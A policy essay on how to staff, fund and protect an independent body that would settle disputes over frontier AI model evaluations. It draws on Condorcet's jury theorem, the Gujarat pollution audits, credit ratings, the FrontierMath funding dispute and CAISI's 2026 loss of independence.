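Thomas proposes that a candidate for an independent seat on the board of his self-regulatory organisation should need a majority among both the industry members and the existing independent members. The government supervisor could veto the choice. The same rule could work for a roster, and both groups would vote before knowing which cases a candidate would hear. Developers could block anyone with a record of finding against them, though a limit on how many candidates each group may reject would help. The first members can't be elected this way, so Thomas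 would have the law either name them or set up a selection committee that includes industry, the supervisor, civil society and political representatives.

The body should vet its members before a dispute begins. POGO reports that the National Academies allow 20 days for public comment on proposed committee members, which is longer than the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted. If the public comments when someone joins the roster, the body only has to check for new conflicts of interest when a case arrives.

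Thomas wants the technical staff to be full-time employees who report to the board. He would also borrow people from developers, but for the committees that draft rules rather than for the technical staff, which is a sensible limit. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could help build general testing software, but shouldn't test OpenAI's models or see a competitor's confidential material. If the panel needs to know how a developer's harness works, the developer's engineers can explain it openly as witnesses.

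### The size of the panel

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that three people answer a yes-or-no question, and that each is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the others. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. A majority of five would be right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. (This works only if members are right more often than not. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of nine would be right only 27% of the time.)

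Real panel members don't err independently, because they may have learned the same methods from the same people and they usually look at the same test results. The table compares the independent case with two simple examples in which each member is still right 70% of the time overall. In the "shared training" column, members all give the same answer in half of the cases because of their common background, and they judge independently in the rest. In the "shared evidence" column, the panel relies on a single test that is misleading in 20% of cases. Each member is right 80% of the time when the test is sound but only 30% when it is misleading.

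| Members | Independent errors | Shared training | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 80% |

If the members all see the same evidence, even a panel of a hundred would be right only about 80% of the time, because a misleading test would nearly always lead the majority to the wrong answer. Better evidence would help much more than extra members. If a second test, with a different harness and different staff, cut the share of misleading results from 20% to 5%, a panel of five would be right 90% of the time instead of 79%. Adding four members instead would raise the 79% by only about two points.

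Partisan members also reduce accuracy. Suppose that one of five members always sides with the developer and the other four judge independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. The panel will be right 92% of the time when the developer is right, but only 65% of the time when the developer is wrong. In some arbitrations, each side appoints one member and a neutral chair completes the panel. If the two appointees always support their own sides, their votes cancel out and the chair decides the case, with a 70% chance of being right. With three neutral members instead of one, the panel has a 78% chance of being right.

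A panel of five members would be reasonable. It has room for the different skills a case requires, and the money for four more seats would be better spent on a second test. The members should come from different fields, and any who have worked for developers should have worked for different ones.

The 70% figure is only an illustration, but a body could measure the actual figure by giving candidates the early evidence from old disputes whose answers are now known. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is a useful test of consistency, but people who had all learned the same mistake would easily pass it.

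## Paying for the body

Even if no member of a panel owns shares in a developer, somebody has to pay for the panel's staff, offices and computing. A payer who dislikes a finding may be able to choose a more agreeable tester next time, or stop paying. The effect of this on findings is usually hard to measure, because nobody knows what the tester would have reported under another arrangement. Four economists measured this effect in India by changing how about half of a group of factories got their pollution audits.

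### The Gujarat pollution audits

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of them chose and paid a private audit firm. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

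*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator from 2009. The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed a private audit. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

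Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

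Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, whereas 59% of the re-checks were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

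The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also seems to have reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network Duflo co-founded, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. That is more favorable than the paper's results, in which the improvement came mainly from water pollution and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

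The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits apparently changed behaviour only where a plant had reason to fear the result. Accurate findings about AI models might also have little effect if nobody acted on them.

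### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes as a package. It is therefore unknown how much of the 80% came from random assignment, central payment or re-checks.

The accuracy bonus has the best evidence of any single part of the new system, because it started a year after the rest. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This comparison wasn't randomised, so something else might have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence for re-checks. After the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients there had recently been re-checked.

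Some firms in the experiment worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was more truthful under the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. Higher pay alone can't explain the difference either, because a firm could have spent the extra money on better work at all its plants.

Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Re-checks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency will continue to win business. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

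Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor and that plants pay a fixed fee. So the plants are paying again, but they can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once bought these ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the debt. By the 2000s, a bank packaging mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire whichever was most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis.

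That figure doesn't prove that fees distorted the ratings, because the agencies had also badly misjudged the housing market. Comparisons between raters who judged the same thing are more informative, and Duflo and colleagues cite two. In the first, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than colleagues who dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency that issuers paid with one that investors paid. Their ratings of the same companies differed most when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

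In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main rating agencies to agree to collect fees upfront, so that they would be paid even if the bank disliked the rating. This removed the reward for a generous rating on the current deal, but generosity could still help an agency win the next one. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities of this kind, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law ordered a study instead, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

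Nguyen and colleagues consider issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to AI developers funding their own evaluators. The resemblance is strongest where a developer can choose among evaluators, as it could among private verifiers under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A single body that every developer had to use would be in a better position, because no developer could switch to another evaluator.

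### The Health Effects Institute

A body can take industry money and keep its reputation. Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research organisation, has received about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The EPA regulates those companies, so each funder has a reason to object if the institute favours the other. Neither funder controls the research. One committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results, which the institute publishes whatever they show.

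Its best-known test concerned two studies of fine particles in the air. The first, a 1993 study, followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The second, from 1995, used data on about 550,000 adults and found a difference of 17% between the most and least polluted areas. The EPA relied on both when it set strict new limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers who ran the first study had promised the participants confidentiality.

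Under an arrangement the institute offered, the original researchers gave their data to a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which the institute had chosen by competition. The team checked the data against original records where it could and repeated the calculations, getting 28% and 18%. The link between particles and deaths remained when the team tried many other explanations and statistical methods, though it was weaker among people with more education. The team also found a link between sulphur dioxide and deaths, so particles may not have been the whole explanation.

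The report came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA set its limits. Some critics kept demanding the raw data, but they could no longer complain that no independent team had checked the work. Joint funding may not explain this success, since the institute also had careful procedures and the original studies were sound. But the arrangement would suit disputes in which a government and a developer distrust each other. If each side paid half, neither could easily dismiss the panel as working for the other. The main weakness is that either funder could leave and withdraw its half of the budget.

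### FrontierMath

There has already been a dispute over who paid for an AI test. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. At the time, no model could solve more than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch did not update its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support until that day.

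In January 2025, a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract had stopped it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Besiroglu said Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on being more open.

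Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the others, people would have reason to suspect that it had been exposed to the solutions to the others. Epoch also held back 20 of the problems in a harder set that it released later that year.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had announced its score for a different version that used more computing, and the set of problems had also changed, so the result wasn't evidence of cheating. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders couldn't check this the previous December, when OpenAI's score was making news, and most didn't know there was anything to check.

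An adjudicator could publish who paid for each test, and what they were allowed to see, before anyone runs it. If the test is meant to settle a dispute, neither party should own the tasks, though a developer could still help pay for them through a common fund.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, a company team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

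On 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor may start work before those standards exist. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

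Each company hires its own auditor, as the plants did under the old system in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), warns that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. Both writers work for firms that could profit from stricter rules, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that they are right to worry. A regulator could look for the same warning sign by comparing an auditor's fee with the cost of the tests it was supposed to run.

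OpenAI moved early, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company says these assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord. He thinks all four are good choices, but says that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale on that scale could influence an assessor far more than an audit fee, so assessors should have to disclose any acquisition talks.

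Refusing a developer's money doesn't guarantee trust either. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. Critics have pointed to personal ties, including a lead investigator's marriage to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An evaluator that takes no fee may also depend on a developer for access to its models and worry about losing that access.

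The accord could adapt the Gujarat system. The six companies would pay into a common fund, and someone outside the industry would assign the auditors at a fixed fee. Purely random assignment might not work, because qualified evaluators are few and specialise in different things. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes time. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

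Re-checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where the colleges measured the same smoke with the same technology. Two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model by using different harnesses, so the second team should repeat the first team's test exactly before trying a better one. An AI body could also include some models whose abilities it already knew, without telling evaluators which ones. A few of these could have a deliberately hidden ability, and the body could reward evaluators for finding it. The economists cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

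### What a body would cost

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of a good AI engineer. The budget below is for a body with 40 technical staff that handles 20 disputes a year. The other figures are illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 40 people at $1 million | $40 million |
| Panel members, lawyers and administrators | 20 people at $300,000 | $6 million |
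| Computing for disputes | 20 disputes at $400,000 | $8 million |
| New test tasks | Ones that developers haven't seen | $6 million |
| Secure offices and equipment | | $5 million |
| Total | | $65 million |

The computing figure comes from the earlier example about hacking company networks. Twenty attempts on each of ten networks, at up to $500 an attempt, would cost up to $100,000. Testing a second model for comparison would double that, and having another team repeat everything with a different harness would double it again, to as much as $400,000. A dispute that required further training of the model could cost much more.

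The US government spends far less than this. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That puts the British institute's budget at around $80 million. CAISI's budget would pay for ten of the 40 engineers and leave nothing for computers. The comparison isn't exact, because both institutes have other work and civil servants earn much less than $1 million. But even at $400,000 per engineer, the body would need $41 million, four times what CAISI has.

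Whether 20 disputes a year would keep 40 engineers busy depends on the size of the disputes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, which is two years of one person's work. Twenty assessments of that size would occupy all 40 engineers for a year. A narrow dispute might need only ten people for two weeks. Twenty of those would keep about eight people busy for a year, or 16 if a second team repeated every test. The rest of the staff would build new tests and be available when several disputes arrived at once. A body with 20 engineers would save $20 million, but it might struggle to meet a two-week deadline in a busy month.

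Most of the budget therefore goes on keeping the body ready to handle disputes. The average cost is $3.25 million per dispute if it handles 20 a year, but almost $12 million if it handles only five, because it would still need $59 million.

### Where the money could come from

The simplest source is an appropriation, money that a legislature votes each year. It keeps the body from depending on developers, and $65 million is a tiny part of the US federal budget. But a government that often appears before the panel could also cut its funds. ABC News reports that some people welcome CAISI's new informal reporting line to the White House because being closer to the president might bring more money, but an adjudicator's budget shouldn't depend on that closeness. OpenAI has also lobbied for more CAISI funding. It may mean well, but a body that needs a developer's help in Congress isn't fully independent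 of that developer.

The FDA charges drug companies user fees, which came to about $4.7 million for a full new drug application in the 2026 fiscal year. These fees differ from issuer-paid ratings because the company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take the application to a rival agency. The fees have let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. However, Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the FDA first negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return for the fees, including meeting review deadlines. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed their data.

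A fee for each dispute would be a bad way to fund an AI body. In a quiet year the fee would be almost $12 million, which would discourage all but the richest companies from asking for a ruling, and the body would have a financial interest in more disputes. A fee for each new frontier model would provide steadier income. If developers released 30 such models in a year, the fee would have to be about $2.2 million. But a few companies would provide nearly all the money, and they would probably expect to negotiate over deadlines, as drug makers do.

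Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This spreads the cost across the whole industry, including people who run foreign or freely downloadable models on American computers, and gives each developer less leverage. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of computing spending. If the charge covered $100 billion of computing, the body would need 0.065% of it, or 65 cents per $1,000. A range of 0.05% to 0.1% would raise between $50 million and $100 million a year.

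Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing and also build AI models or invest in companies that do, so they should have no say over the body's budget. Companies that run models in their own data centres would escape the levy unless they had to pay it on their own use. A government supervisor that approved the budget each year, as Thomas proposes, could underfund the body by keeping it at the minimum, so the minimum has to be high enough to pay for the core staff.

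Nguyen and colleagues, who want safety standards written without industry money, say that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence them. Taken literally, this would rule out funding from a levy that developers ultimately pay, and even from their taxes. The Gujarat experiment suggests a less strict rule, under which companies may provide the money but can't choose the recipient or change the amount.

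An endowment, a large sum that the body invests, would give it the most freedom. If the body spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need about $1.6 billion to cover the $65 million. Few donors could give that much apart from governments, developers and people who grew rich from AI. The body would have to sell any gift of developers' shares immediately, or its income would rise and fall with the companies it judged. An endowment also couldn't grow quickly if testing became more expensive, and the public would have little power over the body if it became careless.

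A levy with limits set by law looks like the best main source of funding, because the body would not have to ask either side for money. The body could keep a year's spending in reserve, and the government could pay separately for any classified facilities. The parties should pay the same whoever wins, because if a losing developer had to cover the cost of its case, the panel would gain financially by finding against it.

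Until a law creates such a levy, a new body would probably have to rely on voluntary contributions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers commit money for several years and, in the same agreement, promise access to their models, including unreleased ones. A developer that disliked a ruling would then find it harder to quietly withdraw the money or the access.

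## Protecting the body from developers and governments

A levy fixed by law would stop developers and governments from cutting the body's budget to punish an unwelcome finding, but both could still put pressure on it in other ways. A developer decides who can test its unreleased models. A government may be able to dismiss the body's members, keep their findings secret or ignore those findings.

### What developers control

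An evaluator with no legal right to test a model has to ask for access at every release. The developer rarely needs to refuse outright, because it can limit the testing time instead, for example by offering three days rather than three weeks. The evaluator has a reason not to complain, because it will want access to the next model too. CAISI depends on developers' goodwill in this way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and commits it to voluntary agreements with developers.

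Developers usually require evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for access, and sometimes control what they publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information, and added that this wasn't true of its other published reports. Developers have good reasons to check a report for trade secrets or dangerous details, but the power to approve the whole text also lets them delay it or bargain over its conclusions. An adjudicator should let a developer mark the passages it considers secret, but the adjudicator should decide what to remove.

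Contracts can also silence people who have left a developer. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. A panel would want former employees as witnesses and sometimes as members, so the law that creates it should cancel any contract term that stops someone from giving the panel evidence.

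The prospect of a later job with a developer is harder to deal with. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that the government needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty" at CAISI, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is a realistic way to recruit engineers who could earn more elsewhere, but someone on a two-year tour will soon need another job, and the developers are the obvious employers. A waiting period before joining a developer helps only if people can afford it. If ten engineers earning $1 million a year left the body each year, paying them half their salary for a one-year wait would cost $5 million a year.

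### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's budget stayed the same in 2026, yet the centre lost much of its independence.

CAISI's first trouble was over its director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Collin Burns in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when Chris Fall resigned in July, a Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In an August letter, Khanna referred to reports that the White House had ousted both men, but also described Fall as having resigned. As of 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

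The public also began to see less of the centre's work. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal linked the pause to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears could justify leaving out technical details, but they don't explain why the public shouldn't learn whether a model had crossed a threshold.

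CAISI continued some work during the pause. It finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published one of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July. NIST lists four assessments of particular models since April, all of them Chinese. In late 2024, under its original name, the centre published joint reports with the British institute on American models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

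CAISI is still testing American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public lacked this kind of evidence about Fable 5, and the assessment includes it only for comparison with a foreign rival.

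The government has an interest in such comparisons. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* describes how Howard Lutnick responded when CAISI reported in 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. He credited President Trump's AI plan for a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". Still, CAISI's findings don't read like propaganda. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the Chinese model was probably the most capable freely downloadable one when it came out. CAISI has also reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship by Chinese models, which would have suited the government's message. But when officials choose which results to release, readers get a distorted picture even if every number is right.

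In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. An Associated Press article published by ABC News on 8 November cited two former government officials as saying that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Critics worry that the centre's findings could be changed or withheld to please the industry. An informal reporting line is also hard to challenge, because there may be no written order to show a court or a congressional committee.

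### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order of 2 June created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that outsiders can't catch a mistake. The director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer could therefore learn that its model had passed the threshold without having seen the threshold or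 being able to examine the test.

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reports. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether developers could still share their models with other governments, which matters because the British institute does much of the outside testing.

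In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), some senators had already asked for the public process and standards behind the restrictions, and suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. An AI body could similarly keep its test tasks secret and publish its thresholds, although a developer might aim to score just below one.

In early September a non-profit ethics watchdog sued the administration in federal court in Washington, accusing officials of failing to hand over information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. A victory might make some documents public, but judges rarely order the release of properly classified material. Even a victory wouldn't give developers a way to contest a finding.

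Liu would add an outside check by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, serve as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. However, the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, would designate them. They would help catch honest mistakes, but a developer in a dispute with the government could hardly regard them as neutral.

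### The case for closeness to the White House

Supporters of CAISI's move towards the White House hope it will bring prominence as well as money. The centre's isolation had reduced its influence. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, but the evaluations had little effect on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. A White House official similarly told The Information that the October move was needed because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions.

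The British institute shows that a body can be close to government and still be effective. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges the institute more influential than CAISI. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the institute's testers found and none that CAISI found.

This is a good argument for keeping a government's own evaluator close to the people it advises. It doesn't apply to an adjudicator, because a developer that had just lost a case against the White House wouldn't trust a ruling from people who reported to it. The government could have both an evaluator and an independent adjudicator, with CAISI giving its evidence to a separate panel and answering the developer's questions about it.

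A bill before the House would write CAISI into law and double its budget to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't protect the centre's findings unless the law also specified who could dismiss the director or block a report.

### The dismissal of the vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and its recommendations help determine which ones insurers must pay for. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and said that without the dismissals the administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028. The members had staggered terms, which are meant to prevent a sudden takeover, but the secretary was still able to remove them all at once.

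Kennedy named eight replacements two days later, some of them known for criticising vaccines, and one withdrew before the first meeting. That month the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, though extensive research had found no evidence that this preservative was harmful. In December it voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, and to leave the choice to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative. In January 2026 the government recommended vaccinating all children against 11 diseases, down from 17, without a vote even by the committee Kennedy had chosen.

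The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Boston suspended the appointments of 13 new members, the new committee's votes and the January changes. He found that the government had probably broken the law on advisory committees, which requires a fair balance of members. The ruling came nine months after the dismissals and did not reinstate the original members. Officials said they expected a higher court to overturn it.

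By then many doctors and states had stopped relying on the committee. The academy had published its own vaccine schedule, and several western states had formed an alliance to issue joint advice. Developers, states and foreign governments could likewise stop relying on an AI panel and each turn to testers they trusted.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect members of independent commissions by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without claiming she had done anything wrong. She sued, and the Court heard Trump v. Slaughter in December. Thomas explains that since the Court's decision, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He concludes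 that an agency's formal independence is no longer a reason to choose it to supervise AI.

The decision weakens two of the models for an AI panel. Trump had already dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against the FAA, in May 2025 and an NRC commissioner that June. An AI panel appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate could probably still make final rulings. But the president could dismiss members for ruling against the Commerce Secretary, and they would know this when they ruled.

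Lawyers might look for an exception in a 1958 case, in which the Court held that the president couldn't remove a member of a commission that only ruled on claims for war damage. An AI panel would also rule on cases, but it would be risky to base a new body on such an old precedent. In May 2025 the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case because of its unusual structure and history, which an AI panel wouldn't share.

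### Private boards and delegated power

This is why Thomas prefers a private non-profit board whose members the president didn't appoint and can't dismiss. Calling a body "private" in law isn't enough to give it that independence. The law that created America's accounting watchdog calls it a non-profit corporation outside the government, but the SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government. In March 2025 Trump dismissed most of the board of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress had set up as an independent non-profit corporation with a presidentially appointed board. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court let them take effect while the case continued.

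A board that really is private faces a different problem, the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing government power to private people without official oversight. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. Thomas writes that a self-regulatory organisation's rules can't take effect until the government approves them, and that some courts have indicated the government must also be able to edit them. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against horse racing's regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject its rules but not rewrite them. Congress then gave the commission the power to rewrite them.

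The doctrine would probably apply to a private panel's findings too, if a finding automatically kept a model off the market. An official whom the president could dismiss would have to be able to review the finding. An American designer therefore has to choose between a government panel that could make final decisions but whose members would have little protection from dismissal, and a private panel whose members could be protected but whose decisions wouldn't be final.

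The extent of the reviewing official's powers would still matter. Thomas would limit the subjects on which a supervisor could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. Similar limits on the review of findings would make it hard for an official to overrule a private panel quietly. The problem doesn't arise when two companies agree by contract to accept a panel's answer, since neither is using government power. It also doesn't arise in every country. The British Parliament could give a public panel both final authority and protection from dismissal, although a later Parliament could take them away.

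### Five defences and their warning signs

No single defence covers all these pressures, and each can fail without anyone formally breaking a rule.

| Defence | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new government filling every seat as terms end | Early dismissal, unless the law separately forbids it | Several members leave before their terms end |
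| Removal only by the board | Dismissal by an official who dislikes a ruling | Abolition of the body, or a board majority expelling a dissenter | Officials settle similar disputes without the body, or members resign without giving reasons |
| A right to publish | Officials or developers burying a finding | Members softening a finding in advance | Reports take longer to appear, or cover only one side's models |
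| Guaranteed access | A developer withholding its next model after a harsh ruling | Delays, or delivery of a version unlike the one on sale | The time left for testing shrinks from case to case |
| Split appointments | One side choosing a majority | Deadlock, or each side choosing loyalists | Seats stay empty, or members vote with whoever appointed them |

Thomas recommends staggered terms of more than four years, but slightly longer terms could still let one president fill most of the seats. If the president makes the appointments and seats fall vacant at an even rate, a president who serves four years will fill 4/*T* of them, where *T* is the length of a term in years. That is 80% of the seats with five-year terms and 67% with six-year terms. The share falls below half only when terms are longer than eight years, which is a long time to keep someone with up-to-date knowledge of AI. Thomas's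 plan largely avoids this problem because the government can only veto candidates.

A veto over appointments creates a different risk, since whoever holds it can leave seats empty. The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking new appointments until too few members remained to hear a case. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would prevent this. To stop either side from using that rule to keep a friendly member in place, an outside institution such as a national academy could appoint a successor if none had been chosen within three months of the end of a term.

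The panel should publish its rulings by default. After a ruling, the developer and the government might have five days to mark passages they consider secret, and the panel would then publish the rest without anyone's permission. The government would probably insist on the final say over classified material, but the law could require the panel to publish its answer to the question, even if only as "yes", "no" or "not determined". Given CAISI's recent record, the body should also list every case it has finished, including those whose details remain secret, so that outsiders can see whether it withholds findings about one side more often.

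Guaranteed access needs a deadline for handing over the model and a penalty for missing it, or a developer could comply so slowly that the ruling came too late to matter.

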